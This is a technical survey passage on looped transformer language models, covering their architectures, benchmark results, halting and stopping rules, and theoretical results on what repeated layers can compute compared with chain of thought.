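Looping the middle layers closed 94 per cent of the gap between the shallow and the deep model on GSM8K, but only 25 per cent on TriviaQA. It also beat looping the whole stack on both mathematics tests, which supports Huginn's layout over Ouro's. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training from different random starts, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

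The same group then built looped mixture-of-experts models and published the code, which makes these models among the best-documented looped models of 2026. The Huginn-style version has 8 billion parameters, uses 0.8 billion in each pass, and was trained on 500 billion tokens. An unlooped model with 112 layers and 32 billion parameters scored 59.0 per cent on TriviaQA, compared with 51.0 for the looped model. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K, 83.6 to 80.8, and both scored 53.4 on MATH500.

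These mathematics scores do not show that loops replace written reasoning. Huginn did poorly on GSM8K when *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* suppressed its written steps, but reached 35 to 42 per cent when it wrote them out, depending on how strictly the grader read its answers.

### Passing on something other than the state

PonderLM (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeats the entire forward pass before it outputs a token. Between passes, it averages token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the next pass receives 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog". The model can therefore keep considering several possible words, whereas writing out a token would commit it to one. A version with 2.8 billion parameters outperformed Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary model more than twice its size, and came close to Pythia-12B.

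In the designs above, a token's second loop cannot start until its first has finished, so two loops take twice as long as one. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Ouro's) removes this wait in two of its three designs. In those two, each loop restarts from the token's original vector and receives only keys and values from the preceding loop, computed from the final outputs of earlier tokens. Those outputs already exist during generation, so a new token needs only one pass.

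The main design, U-MoLT, loops only the lower half of its layers. After training on 400 billion tokens, it outperformed OLMo3, an open transformer design without loops, on the average of ten tests:

| Size | OLMo3 | U-MoLT, 2 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million parameters | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| 3 billion, mixture-of-experts | 60.1 | 62.2 |

In a separate run, the smallest U-MoLT reached OLMo3's final loss after 233 billion tokens, 1.7 times fewer than OLMo3 took. But training with two loops takes about twice the computation per token, so using fewer tokens did not reduce the total compute.

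The speed gain is clearer. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 64 generation steps, an ordinary two-loop model took 1,974 milliseconds, OLMo3 took 1,001 and U-MoLT took 997. In a separate test, switching from two loops to one pass per token hardly changed U-MoLT's predictions. However, both tests used models of about 113 million parameters, and the scores in the table come from running both loops.

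Single-pass generation also changes the source of serial depth. The final output for one token feeds into the lower layers for the next, which an ordinary key-value cache does not allow. A chain of hidden steps can therefore grow with the length of the text without passing through the generated tokens. The length of this chain depends on a token's position, not its difficulty.

### Fixed and variable loops in use

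Looping makes variable depth possible, but most of the results above come from models that ran a fixed number of loops:

| Model | Loops behind the main results | Does the number vary with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | Fixed in one version, set by ACT in another | Yes, with ACT |
| Saunshi and colleagues' models | Fixed for each model | No |
| Huginn | Usually 32, chosen by the user | Only with an optional stopping test |
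| Ouro | 4 | Only if the user turns on its exit gate |
| Huang and colleagues' models | 4, 5 or 8 | No |
| Mixture-of-Loops | 2, or a single pass in generation | No |

PonderLM's abstract describes repeated passes but no rule for varying their number. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats GPT-6 Astra's reported loops as a rumour.

A fixed number of loops is easier to use in practice. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate many answers quickly. The standard software for fast generation requires every token to follow the same path through the network, so it could not handle tokens that exited after different numbers of loops. They first tried generating with all four loops and simulating early exits afterwards, then tried fixing the number at four. Neither approach improved on the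 fine-tuned model, although they suspect the second failed because such small models had little left to gain.

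## How looped transformers decide when to stop

A looped model that varies its depth needs a rule for when to stop looping. One approach is to train a gate that outputs a probability of halting. The other is to end the loop once the latent state or the model's prediction stops changing, which requires no training for halting.

### Gates that output a halting probability

*LT2* describes the ACT form of the gate for looped transformers. After each loop $n$, the gate reads the vector $h_t^{(n)}$ of token $t$, and the token halts at loop

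$$N_t=\min\Big\{n:\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(w^Th_t^{(j)}+b\big)\ge1-\epsilon\Big\}$$

with $\epsilon=0.01$. Graves's network averaged its states, but here the token's vector simply freezes at loop $N_t$ while other tokens continue. Standard software handles such uneven halting badly, as Ouro's developers also found, and this was one more reason why the LT2 models always ran four loops in pretraining.

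*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) used PonderNet's halting probabilities in a 12-layer model whose layers each loop separately, up to three, five or seven times. A layer's output is the average of its states over all permitted iterations, weighted by those probabilities, so they change how much each iteration counts but don't save computation. Even without a ponder cost, later layers came to use more iterations than early ones, and the increase began only after the model had become fairly good at predicting text.

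With up to three iterations, this model needed 1.69 bits per byte to predict the answers to mathematics problems, compared with 2.16 for an unlooped 12-layer model and 1.80 for one with 36 different layers. On commonsense questions it scored 50.1 per cent, compared with 47.7 for the 12-layer model and 52.3 for the 36-layer model. Because neither comparison model loops, these results show the benefit of looping, not of the gate.

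Ouro's gate also follows PonderNet. It outputs a halting value $\lambda_j$ after each loop, and a token exits at the first loop where the total probability of having halted reaches a threshold $q$:

$$t_{\text{exit}}=\min\Big\{m:1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-\lambda_j)\ge q\Big\}$$

If no earlier loop reaches the threshold, the token exits at loop 4. Zhu and colleagues explain that the training loss alone would push every exit to this last loop, because later loops usually predict better and the gate shifts probability towards them. Those loops then count for more in the loss and improve further, so the gate shifts even more probability to them. To prevent this, they add a term to the loss that favours spreading out the exit probabilities, which is equivalent to PonderNet's KL term with a uniform prior.

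In a second training stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. The target probability of continuing after loop $t$ was

$$w_t=\sigma\big(50\,(I_t-0.005)\big),\qquad I_t=\max(0,\;\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss after $t$ loops. A loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. A loop that brings no improvement gives 0.44, so the target for halting never rises above 0.56. The target also depends on whether the loop just completed helped, which is only a rough guide to whether the next one will.

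### Stopping when the state settles

Halting at a fixed point goes back to *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). If repeating a layer eventually leaves the state unchanged, the final state satisfies $z^*=f(z^*;x)$, where $f$ is the layer and $x$ is the input. A deep equilibrium model uses this $z^*$ as its output. Instead of looping, it can find $z^*$ by solving $f(z;x)-z=0$ with any root-finding algorithm, such as Newton's method. The solver can run until its answer is accurate enough, so the designer doesn't choose a number of layers.

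Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, applied this idea to a looped transformer called FPRM. It stops when

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert z_i-f(z_i;x)\rVert_\infty}{\lVert f(z_i;x)\rVert_\infty+\epsilon}<\tau$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the size of a vector's largest entry, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\tau=0.1$, the value in their tests of halting, the largest change must be less than a tenth of the largest entry. The same idea works on predictions, where the loops end once the KL divergence between two successive output distributions falls below a threshold:

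$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{n}\,\|\,p_{n-1})<\tau$$

The state is certain to settle if every loop is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some constant factor. But a strongly contracting network can compute less, so Movahedi and colleagues start training with a strong contraction and let the network adjust it. On some inputs the trained network then circles a fixed point without reaching it. They correct this by taking only part of each step:

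$$z_{i+1}=\eta f(z_i;x)+(1-\eta)z_i$$

Suppose $f(z)=-1.2z$, whose fixed point is 0. Starting from 1, full steps give −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, each further from 0. With $\eta=0.5$, the first two steps give −0.1 and 0.01, which approach 0. FPRM lowers $\eta$ whenever $r_i$ stops improving and halts when $\eta$ becomes very small, so it sometimes halts before the state has converged.

Looped language models can also settle if their design encourages it. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), starting from random noise and injecting the input at every loop push the core towards a fixed point that depends on the input, rather than towards memorising a number of loops. In Huginn, Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once each further loop changed its vector by less than 2 per cent. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. This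 definition can only be applied after the later loops have run, because a vector that barely changes in one loop may still change in the next.

### A settled state can hold a wrong answer

The equation $z^*=f(z^*;x)$ contains no term for the correct answer, so a state can converge to a wrong one. Suppose each loop moves the state halfway towards 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and that 1 stands for the right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A state that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, while one that starts at −0.2 moves to −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9. The changes are the same size in both runs, so a convergence rule stops both at the same loop and does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

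*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "spurious fixed points" for stable states that give wrong answers. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found them in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network for puzzles. On one puzzle, the state reached a wrong fixed point and stayed near it for a long time before jumping to the right one. A convergence rule could have ended the run during that pause. When the researchers started the network near the right fixed point, it was correct within one or two steps, but when they started it near the wrong one, it sometimes never left.

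The answer can also be final while the state is still changing. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), a looped network doing addition reached its final answer within about five steps, although its latent state never settled. On running sums, a network whose state behaved in much the same way fell from 100 to 65 per cent accuracy with further steps. Changes in the state are still informative, since *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) found that they shrink sharply once a computation is complete.

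Confidence has a similar weakness as a stopping signal. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that injecting strong noise into Ouro models made them more confident after every loop and made their top-ranked token stop changing earlier. A rule that stops at a confidence threshold would have ended these noisy runs sooner than normal ones.

### Gates against simpler measures

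Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that a trained gate affects what the network learns at each loop as well as where it stops. PonderNet's loss weights each loop's error by the probability of halting there. If the gate gives loop 1 a probability of 0.05, the error there is multiplied by 0.05, so training does little to improve the answer at that loop. A poor result could therefore come from a gate that stops at the wrong loop or from a lack of good states to stop at.

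To separate these causes, Popescu and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression. Some models had a gate. For the others, the loss used fixed weights, the same for every input, instead of halting probabilities, and the researchers added a stopping rule only after training. This rule stops the model when the margin, the gap between the scores of the two most likely answers, exceeds a threshold.

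The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy. All the models have a prior or fixed weights that favour early loops:

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% correct | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same number of loops for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
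| Two-layer gate | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The researchers then froze trained models and fitted new gates that could not alter the states. On a model trained with fixed weights, the new gates stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy. On a model trained together with a gate, a new gate did no better than the old one. The states produced by joint training therefore caused most of the problem. One gate-trained model got 76.1 per cent right even when it ran all six loops, compared with 100 per cent for a model trained with fixed weights.

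Halting rules based on confidence also worked better than those based on convergence here. On the same fixed-weight model, a rule based on the probability of the top answer stopped after 1.26 loops on average, with every answer correct. A rule that compared successive predictions took 2.32 loops. A rule based on when the latent state stopped changing took 5.80 loops and was slower than running all six loops without a halting test. A convergence rule needs at least one extra loop to detect that nothing has changed, and the state may keep changing after the answer is fixed.

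Popescu and colleagues could not retrain Ouro, so they compared only stopping rules on it. Across two model sizes and six multiple-choice benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's gate in five of twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most accuracy differences were below one percentage point. Ouro's gate is thus about as good as a simple threshold.

### Training a gate on the best stopping point

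*RecurTrace*, published in September 2026, trains the gate on what later loops turned out to achieve. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, took a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, froze it, and looped three of its middle layers. They also added a small attention module that lets each looped layer read its own states from earlier loops. They then compared stopping rules on 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, which the model had to answer without written reasoning:

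| Stopping rule | Average loops | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 loop | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Fixed, 2 loops | 2.00 | 54.7 |
| Fixed, 8 loops | 8.00 | 53.6 |
| Fixed, 16 loops | 16.00 | 47.5 |
| ACT or PonderNet | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| CALM, using the margin | 5.63 | 54.1 |
| RecurTrace, at least 2 loops | 2.04 | 56.9 |

ACT and PonderNet stopped after one loop at all six penalty strengths that Wang and colleagues tried. Most questions already had a low loss after one loop, and the penalty outweighed the gain on the few that more loops would have helped. Both methods were designed for settings where training can make the later loops more useful, but here the model was frozen. CALM's rule stops the loops once the model is confident. This may never happen on a question the model can't solve, so the loops continue without benefit.

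RecurTrace's gate learns from labels that the researchers computed by running about 5,000 training examples through 16 loops. The label after loop $t$ is "continue" if any later loop has a loss lower by more than $\delta=0.01$:

$$y_t=1\ \text{ if }\ \min_{t<t'\le16}\ell_{t'}<\ell_t-\delta,\quad\text{otherwise }0$$

Suppose the losses after the first five loops are 1.20, 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.72, and no later loop gets below 0.70. The label is "continue" after loops 1, 2 and 3 and "stop" after loop 4. Ouro's formula would lower the target for continuing to 0.44 after loop 3 because that loop raised the loss, even though loop 4 has the lowest loss.

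At test time, the gate uses the average of the prompt's vectors to set the number of loops once per question. The model uses that number for every token of its answer.

### Do harder inputs get more loops?

On artificial tasks, looped transformers clearly use more loops for harder inputs. Popescu and colleagues' models stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations, and their trained gates gave later loops more probability on those expressions. FPRM used more loops on Sudoku puzzles with more empty cells and when combining longer sequences of permutations. After training on permutation sequences of length 32, it was 98 per cent accurate at length 128 on both versions of the task. On one version, adding an ACT gate to another looped network reduced that network's accuracy at length 128 from 91 to 65 per cent. The two networks also differ in other ways, so comparing them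 doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, and FPRM has not been shown to work on natural language.

In language models the effect is much weaker. Wang and colleagues classed a question as hard if the model got it wrong after one loop. With the settings behind the table, hard questions got only 0.06 more loops than easy ones, because 97.3 per cent of questions stopped at the minimum of two. Using a more permissive threshold and removing that minimum raised the difference to 0.59 loops (3.10 for hard questions and 2.50 for easy ones), but accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, lower than when every question got two loops.

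There is little evidence that Ouro's gate responds to difficulty. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that almost all tokens exit at loop 2 or 3, none exit at loop 1, and most exit at the same loop as the previous token. They attribute this to the uniform prior, which applies to each token separately. If the gate matched that prior exactly, the cumulative probability of halting would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after loops 1 to 4, so with a threshold of 0.3 every token would exit at loop 2. In the Thinking models, nearly all prompt tokens and about 80 per cent of generated tokens did exit at loop 2 with that threshold.

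To fix this, they apply the prior to the exit distribution averaged over all tokens in a training batch. Suppose four tokens in a four-loop model are each certain to exit at a different loop. Ouro's KL term would penalise each token by $\log4$, or 1.39, but the average distribution is uniform, so the new penalty is zero. In models of 160 million parameters trained from scratch, this change made tokens exit at widely different depths.

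### Gains over a fixed number of loops

Exits in Ouro's released code save no computation when the model generates text. Every token still runs all four loops, because later tokens may need its keys and values from each of them. Mishra and colleagues let a token that exits at loop 2 supply its loop-2 keys and values to the later loops of other tokens. This worked without retraining. The table gives the average score of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on six tests of mathematics, science and programming:

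| Stopping rule | Average loops | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.00 | 48.9 |
| Gate, threshold 0.3 | 2.30 | 58.5 |
| Gate, threshold 0.45 | 2.60 | 60.6 |
| Fixed | 3.00 | 61.8 |
| Gate, threshold 0.5 | 3.00 | 62.0 |
| Fixed | 4.00 | 62.1 |

The gate is useful when computation is limited. Giving three loops to 30 per cent of questions and two to the rest would also average 2.30 loops but would score about 52.8, nearly six points less than the gate. At an average of three loops, the gate has no real advantage over running three loops on everything. Comparing the gate with randomly chosen exits would show how much its choice of tokens contributes.

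RecurTrace scored 2.2 points higher than the best fixed number of loops while using almost the same compute. The minimum of two loops was essential because without it the gate mostly stopped after one. The whole gain came from about 65 questions on which the model continued past loop 2. Its answers changed from wrong to right on 56 of them and from right to wrong on 3. On five other benchmarks, each with its own gate and threshold, the gain over the best fixed number was 0.8 to 2.4 points.

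A perfect stopping rule, which picks a loop with the right answer whenever there is one, would score 61.0 per cent on MathQA. That is 6.3 points more than using two loops for every question, and RecurTrace achieves about a third of this gain. Some of the rest may be unattainable, because the perfect rule uses the correct answers to choose a loop and so also benefits from lucky guesses at any of 16 loops. Of the 1,087 questions the model got wrong with two loops, it got only 151 right at any other depth. No stopping rule could have corrected the other 936, which make up 39 per cent of the test.

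## What looped transformers can compute in principle

A stopping rule only determines which of the loops' answers is used. We can use complexity theory to work out what those answers could be if the weights were ideal. This field is the study of how the resources a problem requires grow with the input length, $n$. For a looped transformer, the main resource is the number of loops.

### From constant to unbounded loops

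Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, four of which matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
- NC lets the depth grow too, but only like a power of $\log n$. Many processors working together can solve these problems quickly.
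- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if the steps have to happen one after another.
- PSPACE limits the memory to a polynomial amount but sets no limit on time.

Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. NC divides into levels TC¹, TC² and so on, where the circuit depth for TCᵏ grows like $(\log n)^k$ for inputs of length $n$. Each class contains the ones before it, and most theorists believe that each is strictly larger.

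Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that loops match these levels exactly. With about $(\log n)^d$ loops, and blank tokens to work in, a looped transformer can solve every problem in TC$^d$ and no others. The table extends this to larger numbers of loops:

| Number of loops | At $n=1{,}024$ | Problems it can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
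| Constant | The same as for any $n$ | TC⁰ | Sorting numbers |
| $\log n$ | 10 | TC¹ | Finding out whether a route connects two points |
| A power of $\log n$ | 100 for $(\log n)^2$ | NC | Solving linear equations |
| A power of $n$ | About a million for $n^2$ | P | Computing the output of any given circuit |
| Unbounded | No limit | PSPACE | Deciding who can force a win in the board game Hex |

In the row for P, polynomially many loops can solve only problems in P because each loop takes polynomial time. They can solve all of these problems because the model can evaluate a circuit level by level, with each loop computing the gates whose inputs are ready.

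In the last row, the number of tokens is still polynomial, so the memory is too, and the model cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. It can solve every problem in PSPACE by simulating one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, in each loop. The blank tokens serve as the tape.

Sudoku on grids of any size is in PSPACE but probably not in P. A looped network that solved every such puzzle would therefore probably need more than polynomially many loops on the hardest ones.

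### What the theorems assume

Most of these results allow each number in the network about $\log n$ bits, which is enough to give every position its own label (10 bits for 1,024 positions, 20 for a million). *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) examines other precisions. If the number of bits stays constant, $(\log n)^d$ loops give a class called AC$^d$, which has no majority gates and is therefore weaker at counting. Using more than $\log n$ bits adds no computational power. With either constant or $\log n$ precision, the class approaches NC as $d$ grows.

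The blank tokens, called padding, hold intermediate results. The theorems allow the number of padding tokens to grow polynomially with the length $n$ of the text. If it grows as $n^2$, a text of 1,000 tokens gets a million padding tokens. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers of realistic width cannot solve every problem in these classes without padding.

Another assumption, uniformity, concerns how the weights may depend on the input length $n$. A real model uses the same weights for every length. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, allow a different model for each length, with vectors that grow polynomially in $n$. They prove that $T(n)$ loops then match majority-gate circuits of depth $T(n)$, for any polynomial $T$.

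Without uniformity, models can be unrealistically powerful. Svete and colleagues give the example of deciding, from a string of $n$ ones, whether the $n$th Turing machine ever halts. No computer program can do this for every $n$, but a separate model for each length could store the right answer.

| Result | Precision | Extra room | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal: $(\log n)^d$ loops give TC$^d$ | About $\log n$ bits | Polynomial padding | The same for all lengths |
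| Svete and colleagues: AC$^d$ or TC$^d$ | Constant for AC$^d$, $\log n$ bits or more for TC$^d$ | Polynomial padding | May depend on length, if a simple program can generate them |
| Xu and Sato: $T(n)$ loops give depth $T(n)$ | About $\log n$ bits | Vectors of polynomial length | Unrestricted for each length |

Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise attention by assuming that it goes only to the highest-scoring token, or is split equally if several tie. Svete and colleagues show that this assumption makes little difference, because softmax attention gives the same complexity classes if the weights can depend on input length.

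### Reaching the end of a 16-node path

Suppose 16 nodes lie in a row, with an edge from each to the next, and a network must determine whether node 16 is reachable from node 1. It could start at node 1 and mark the next node in each loop, reaching node 16 after 15 loops.

A faster method keeps a table $B(i,j)$ for all pairs of nodes, with a 1 wherever it has found a route from $i$ to $j$. At the start, this is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each edge, plus a 1 for each node paired with itself. Each loop squares the matrix and replaces every nonzero entry with 1:

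$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)=1\ \text{ if some node } k \text{ has } B_\ell(i,k)=B_\ell(k,j)=1$$

Two routes of up to four edges join into one of up to eight, so the distance covered doubles in every loop:

| Loops completed | Longest distance covered | Connected pairs found, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 29 |
| 2 | 4 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 | 92 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 |

In the fourth loop, the method joins the route from node 1 to node 9 with the route from node 9 to node 16, so four loops are enough. A path of 1,024 nodes would need ten.

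*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with one fixed set of weights can determine whether a path connects two vertices in any graph. The transformer has 17 opening layers, two looped layers and one closing layer. For a graph with $n$ vertices, it needs about $\log n$ bits of numerical precision and $n^3$ padding tokens. Each padding token represents a triple $(i,k,j)$ and checks whether $k$ links $i$ to $j$. The table entry for each pair $(i,j)$ then checks whether any $k$ links them.

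Saving depth therefore requires a lot of width. For 16 nodes, the fast method uses a table of 256 entries and 4,096 padding tokens, whereas the slow one needs only 16 marks. By Merrill and Sabharwal's count, an 80-layer transformer could handle graphs of 2.1 billion nodes, but it would need about $10^{28}$ padding tokens, so width would limit the model long before depth did.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same doubling idea for regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. One example is tracking the order of five cards through a series of $n$ swaps. The transformer combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then fours, then eights, which takes $\log n$ rounds. This construction needs no padding, and the weights are again the same for every length.

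Unless NC equals P, however, the hardest problems in P need more than any fixed power of $\log n$ loops. One example is evaluating a circuit in which each level depends on the one before. For such problems, no known way of combining partial results avoids going through most of the steps in order.

### Is a looped transformer Turing complete?

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The machine's tape is endless, so these computations can need any amount of memory. The Universal Transformer with ACT halting is often described as Turing complete, but the claim holds only "under certain conditions", a qualifier that *LoopCoder-v2* includes.

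Suppose a looped model reads 1,000 positions, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, and stores every number in 16 bits. Its latent state then contains

$$1{,}000\times4{,}096\times16=65{,}536{,}000\text{ bits}$$

or about 65.5 million. The state can take at most $2^{65{,}536{,}000}$ different values, a number with nearly 20 million digits. If the loop is deterministic and runs long enough, it must eventually return to a state it has been in before. From then on it repeats the same cycle, and if the halting mechanism did not stop it the first time round, it never will. A Turing machine can avoid such repetition by writing on fresh tape.

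One way around this is to let precision grow. A single number with unlimited binary digits can store a whole tape. To add a bit $b$ at the front of a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the network computes $(x+b)/2$, and to remove it, the network computes $2x-b$. With 16 bits, the number holds only 16 symbols. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) reports that the earliest proofs that transformers are Turing complete relied on growing precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, because it cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length.

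The other way is to add positions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) states the condition as looping plus a large enough context. A construction by Giannou and colleagues turns a looped transformer into a general-purpose computer. But its input contains both the program and its working memory, as Zhang points out in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), so the memory has to be supplied before the loops begin.

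Letting a looped transformer choose when to halt does not give it precision or positions. The choice is also limited in practice, because the halting code that Dehghani and colleagues published for the Universal Transformer also stops at a preset maximum number of steps.

Zhang's proof shows how little memory extra loops add. To simulate $T$ loops on $n$ positions, with vectors of length $d$ and $p$ bits per number, a computer needs memory of the order of

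$$ndp+\log n+\log T$$

A looped transformer overwrites its old state with the new one in each loop, so the only part of its memory that grows with the number of loops is the loop counter. A billion loops require a 30-bit counter.

This limit rules out Turing completeness but not extensive search. A laptop also has finite memory and would eventually have to repeat a state, but that would take too long to matter in practice. Depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts and backs up at dead ends, needs little memory. For a Sudoku grid, it has to store only the digits it is currently trying and the choices still open. A looped transformer with a vector for every cell has room for that, and extra loops let it search for more steps. A search that keeps every promising candidate at once would run out of memory much sooner.

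Memory matters more in what Zhang calls a compressed loop, which carries only a few vectors, or slots, from one iteration to the next and rereads the unchanged input each time. Zhang proves that if the total state grows only like a power of $\log n$, even a huge number of iterations cannot solve the hardest problems in P, assuming P contains problems that need more memory than that. Huginn and Ouro are not compressed loops, because they keep a vector for every token.

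Zhang also tested small trained models. Each of 16 cells pointed to another cell, and the model had to trace as many as eight chains of pointers at once and report where each one ended. When a compressed loop had fewer slots than chains, its average accuracy was 4.1 per cent. A loop with a vector for every cell was almost perfect on two, four and eight chains. The experiment shows that too few slots cause failure, but all the models ran 16 loops, so it doesn't test whether more loops could have made up for the shortage.

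### Loops and written steps

Each forward pass in a chain of thought adds one token, while each loop of a looped transformer updates every position at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares how the two evaluate circuits. A chain of thought can compute one gate per token, so the number of tokens grows with the number of gates, whereas a looped transformer can compute a whole level per loop, so the number of loops grows with the number of levels. A circuit with 1,000 gates in ten levels would take about 1,000 tokens or, if the model is wide enough, about ten loops.

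A very short chain of thought adds almost no power. For example, $\log_2 n$ steps with two possible tokens each can produce only $n$ different texts, and a fixed-depth network can check all of them in parallel without writing any. But a transformer looped $\log_2 n$ times can solve graph reachability, which is probably outside TC⁰.

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on tasks that suit parallel computation. The table shows their accuracy in per cent:

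| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reachability, 32 nodes | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

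On permutations, the looped model scored at chance with four loops and perfectly with six, which is exactly $\log_2 64$. But a loop takes much more computation than a written step. Six loops over 64 positions make 384 updates, while reading 64 tokens and writing 32 makes only 96. Xu and Sato argue that comparing loops with written steps is still fair for waiting time, because hardware can update many positions at once.

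Saunshi and colleagues proved that loops can also imitate a chain of thought one step at a time, if each written step follows deterministically from the last. The model needs blank positions to hold the results. A chain of thought creates its own positions as it goes, so its memory grows with its running time. Zhou and Lu recount that this is why chain of thought can be Turing complete even with a constant number of bits per number. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cautions that the many published constructions all assume different formal models of a transformer.

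A chain of thought's memory grows with each token but stays small at realistic lengths. At Vegesna and Dahal's estimate of 17 bits per token, a model would need to write nearly four million tokens to match the 65.5 million bits in the example, although it may be unable to use all those bits. The growth makes a decisive difference only when a problem needs more working memory than the loop was given at the start.

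A transformer that generates a chain of thought of polynomial length, and can always see all of it, can solve only problems in P. A padded looped transformer can in theory go further, up to PSPACE, because it can reuse the same memory for more than polynomially many loops.

Chain of thought can also use randomness, because the software usually draws each token at random. This helps with approximate counting. Suppose we want to know how many settings of 100 switches satisfy at least one of several conditions, such as "1 and 7 are on" or "3 is on and 12 is off". There are too many settings to check them all, but randomised methods can estimate the number from a sample. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of thought can make such estimates for some counting problems where a deterministic loop with polynomially many steps cannot.

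That proof assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many theorists suspect the opposite, that any efficient randomised algorithm has a deterministic counterpart that is at most polynomially slower. The advantage also comes from the randomness rather than the writing. Huginn starts its loops from random noise, so the theorem as it stands does not cover it.

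Models can combine loops and written steps. Zhou and Lu construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine with $L$ loops for each token it writes. As long as $L$ is not too large for the machine's memory, the transformer writes $1/L$ as many tokens as the version without loops and looks back over a window $1/L$ as long. With ten loops per token, a simulation that would take 10,000 tokens takes about 1,000.

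The total memory doesn't shrink, because each loop has its own key-value cache and the caches together still hold the whole tape. Zhou and Lu also assume that the input is already in those caches and don't count the computation needed to put it there. Given their result, the length of a written chain is a poor measure of how many serial steps a model took.

### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the theorems also leave open what happens when a block runs for more loops than it did in training. In the reachability example, a block might learn to double distances correctly for four loops and produce nonsense on the fifth.

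Sometimes theory and training agree well. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a sequence of permutations of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Taking the best run at each depth, they found that the number of layers needed was

$$4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

Each doubling of the length thus took about five more layers. The paper's constructions need four more with separate weights for each layer and eight more with looped layers. By contrast, doubling the width of a six-layer model extended the sequence by only about seven steps. These results are good evidence that training can find a solution whose depth grows like $\log n$, but they provide little evidence about looped models because the trained models did not share weights between layers.

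A more direct result exists for a simpler task, in which the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and the model has to predict the output for a new input. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that the weights with the lowest possible training loss make $L$ loops carry out exactly $L$ steps of gradient descent on those pairs. This guarantee does not extend to the training of real language models, which are far more complicated than the ones in the proof.

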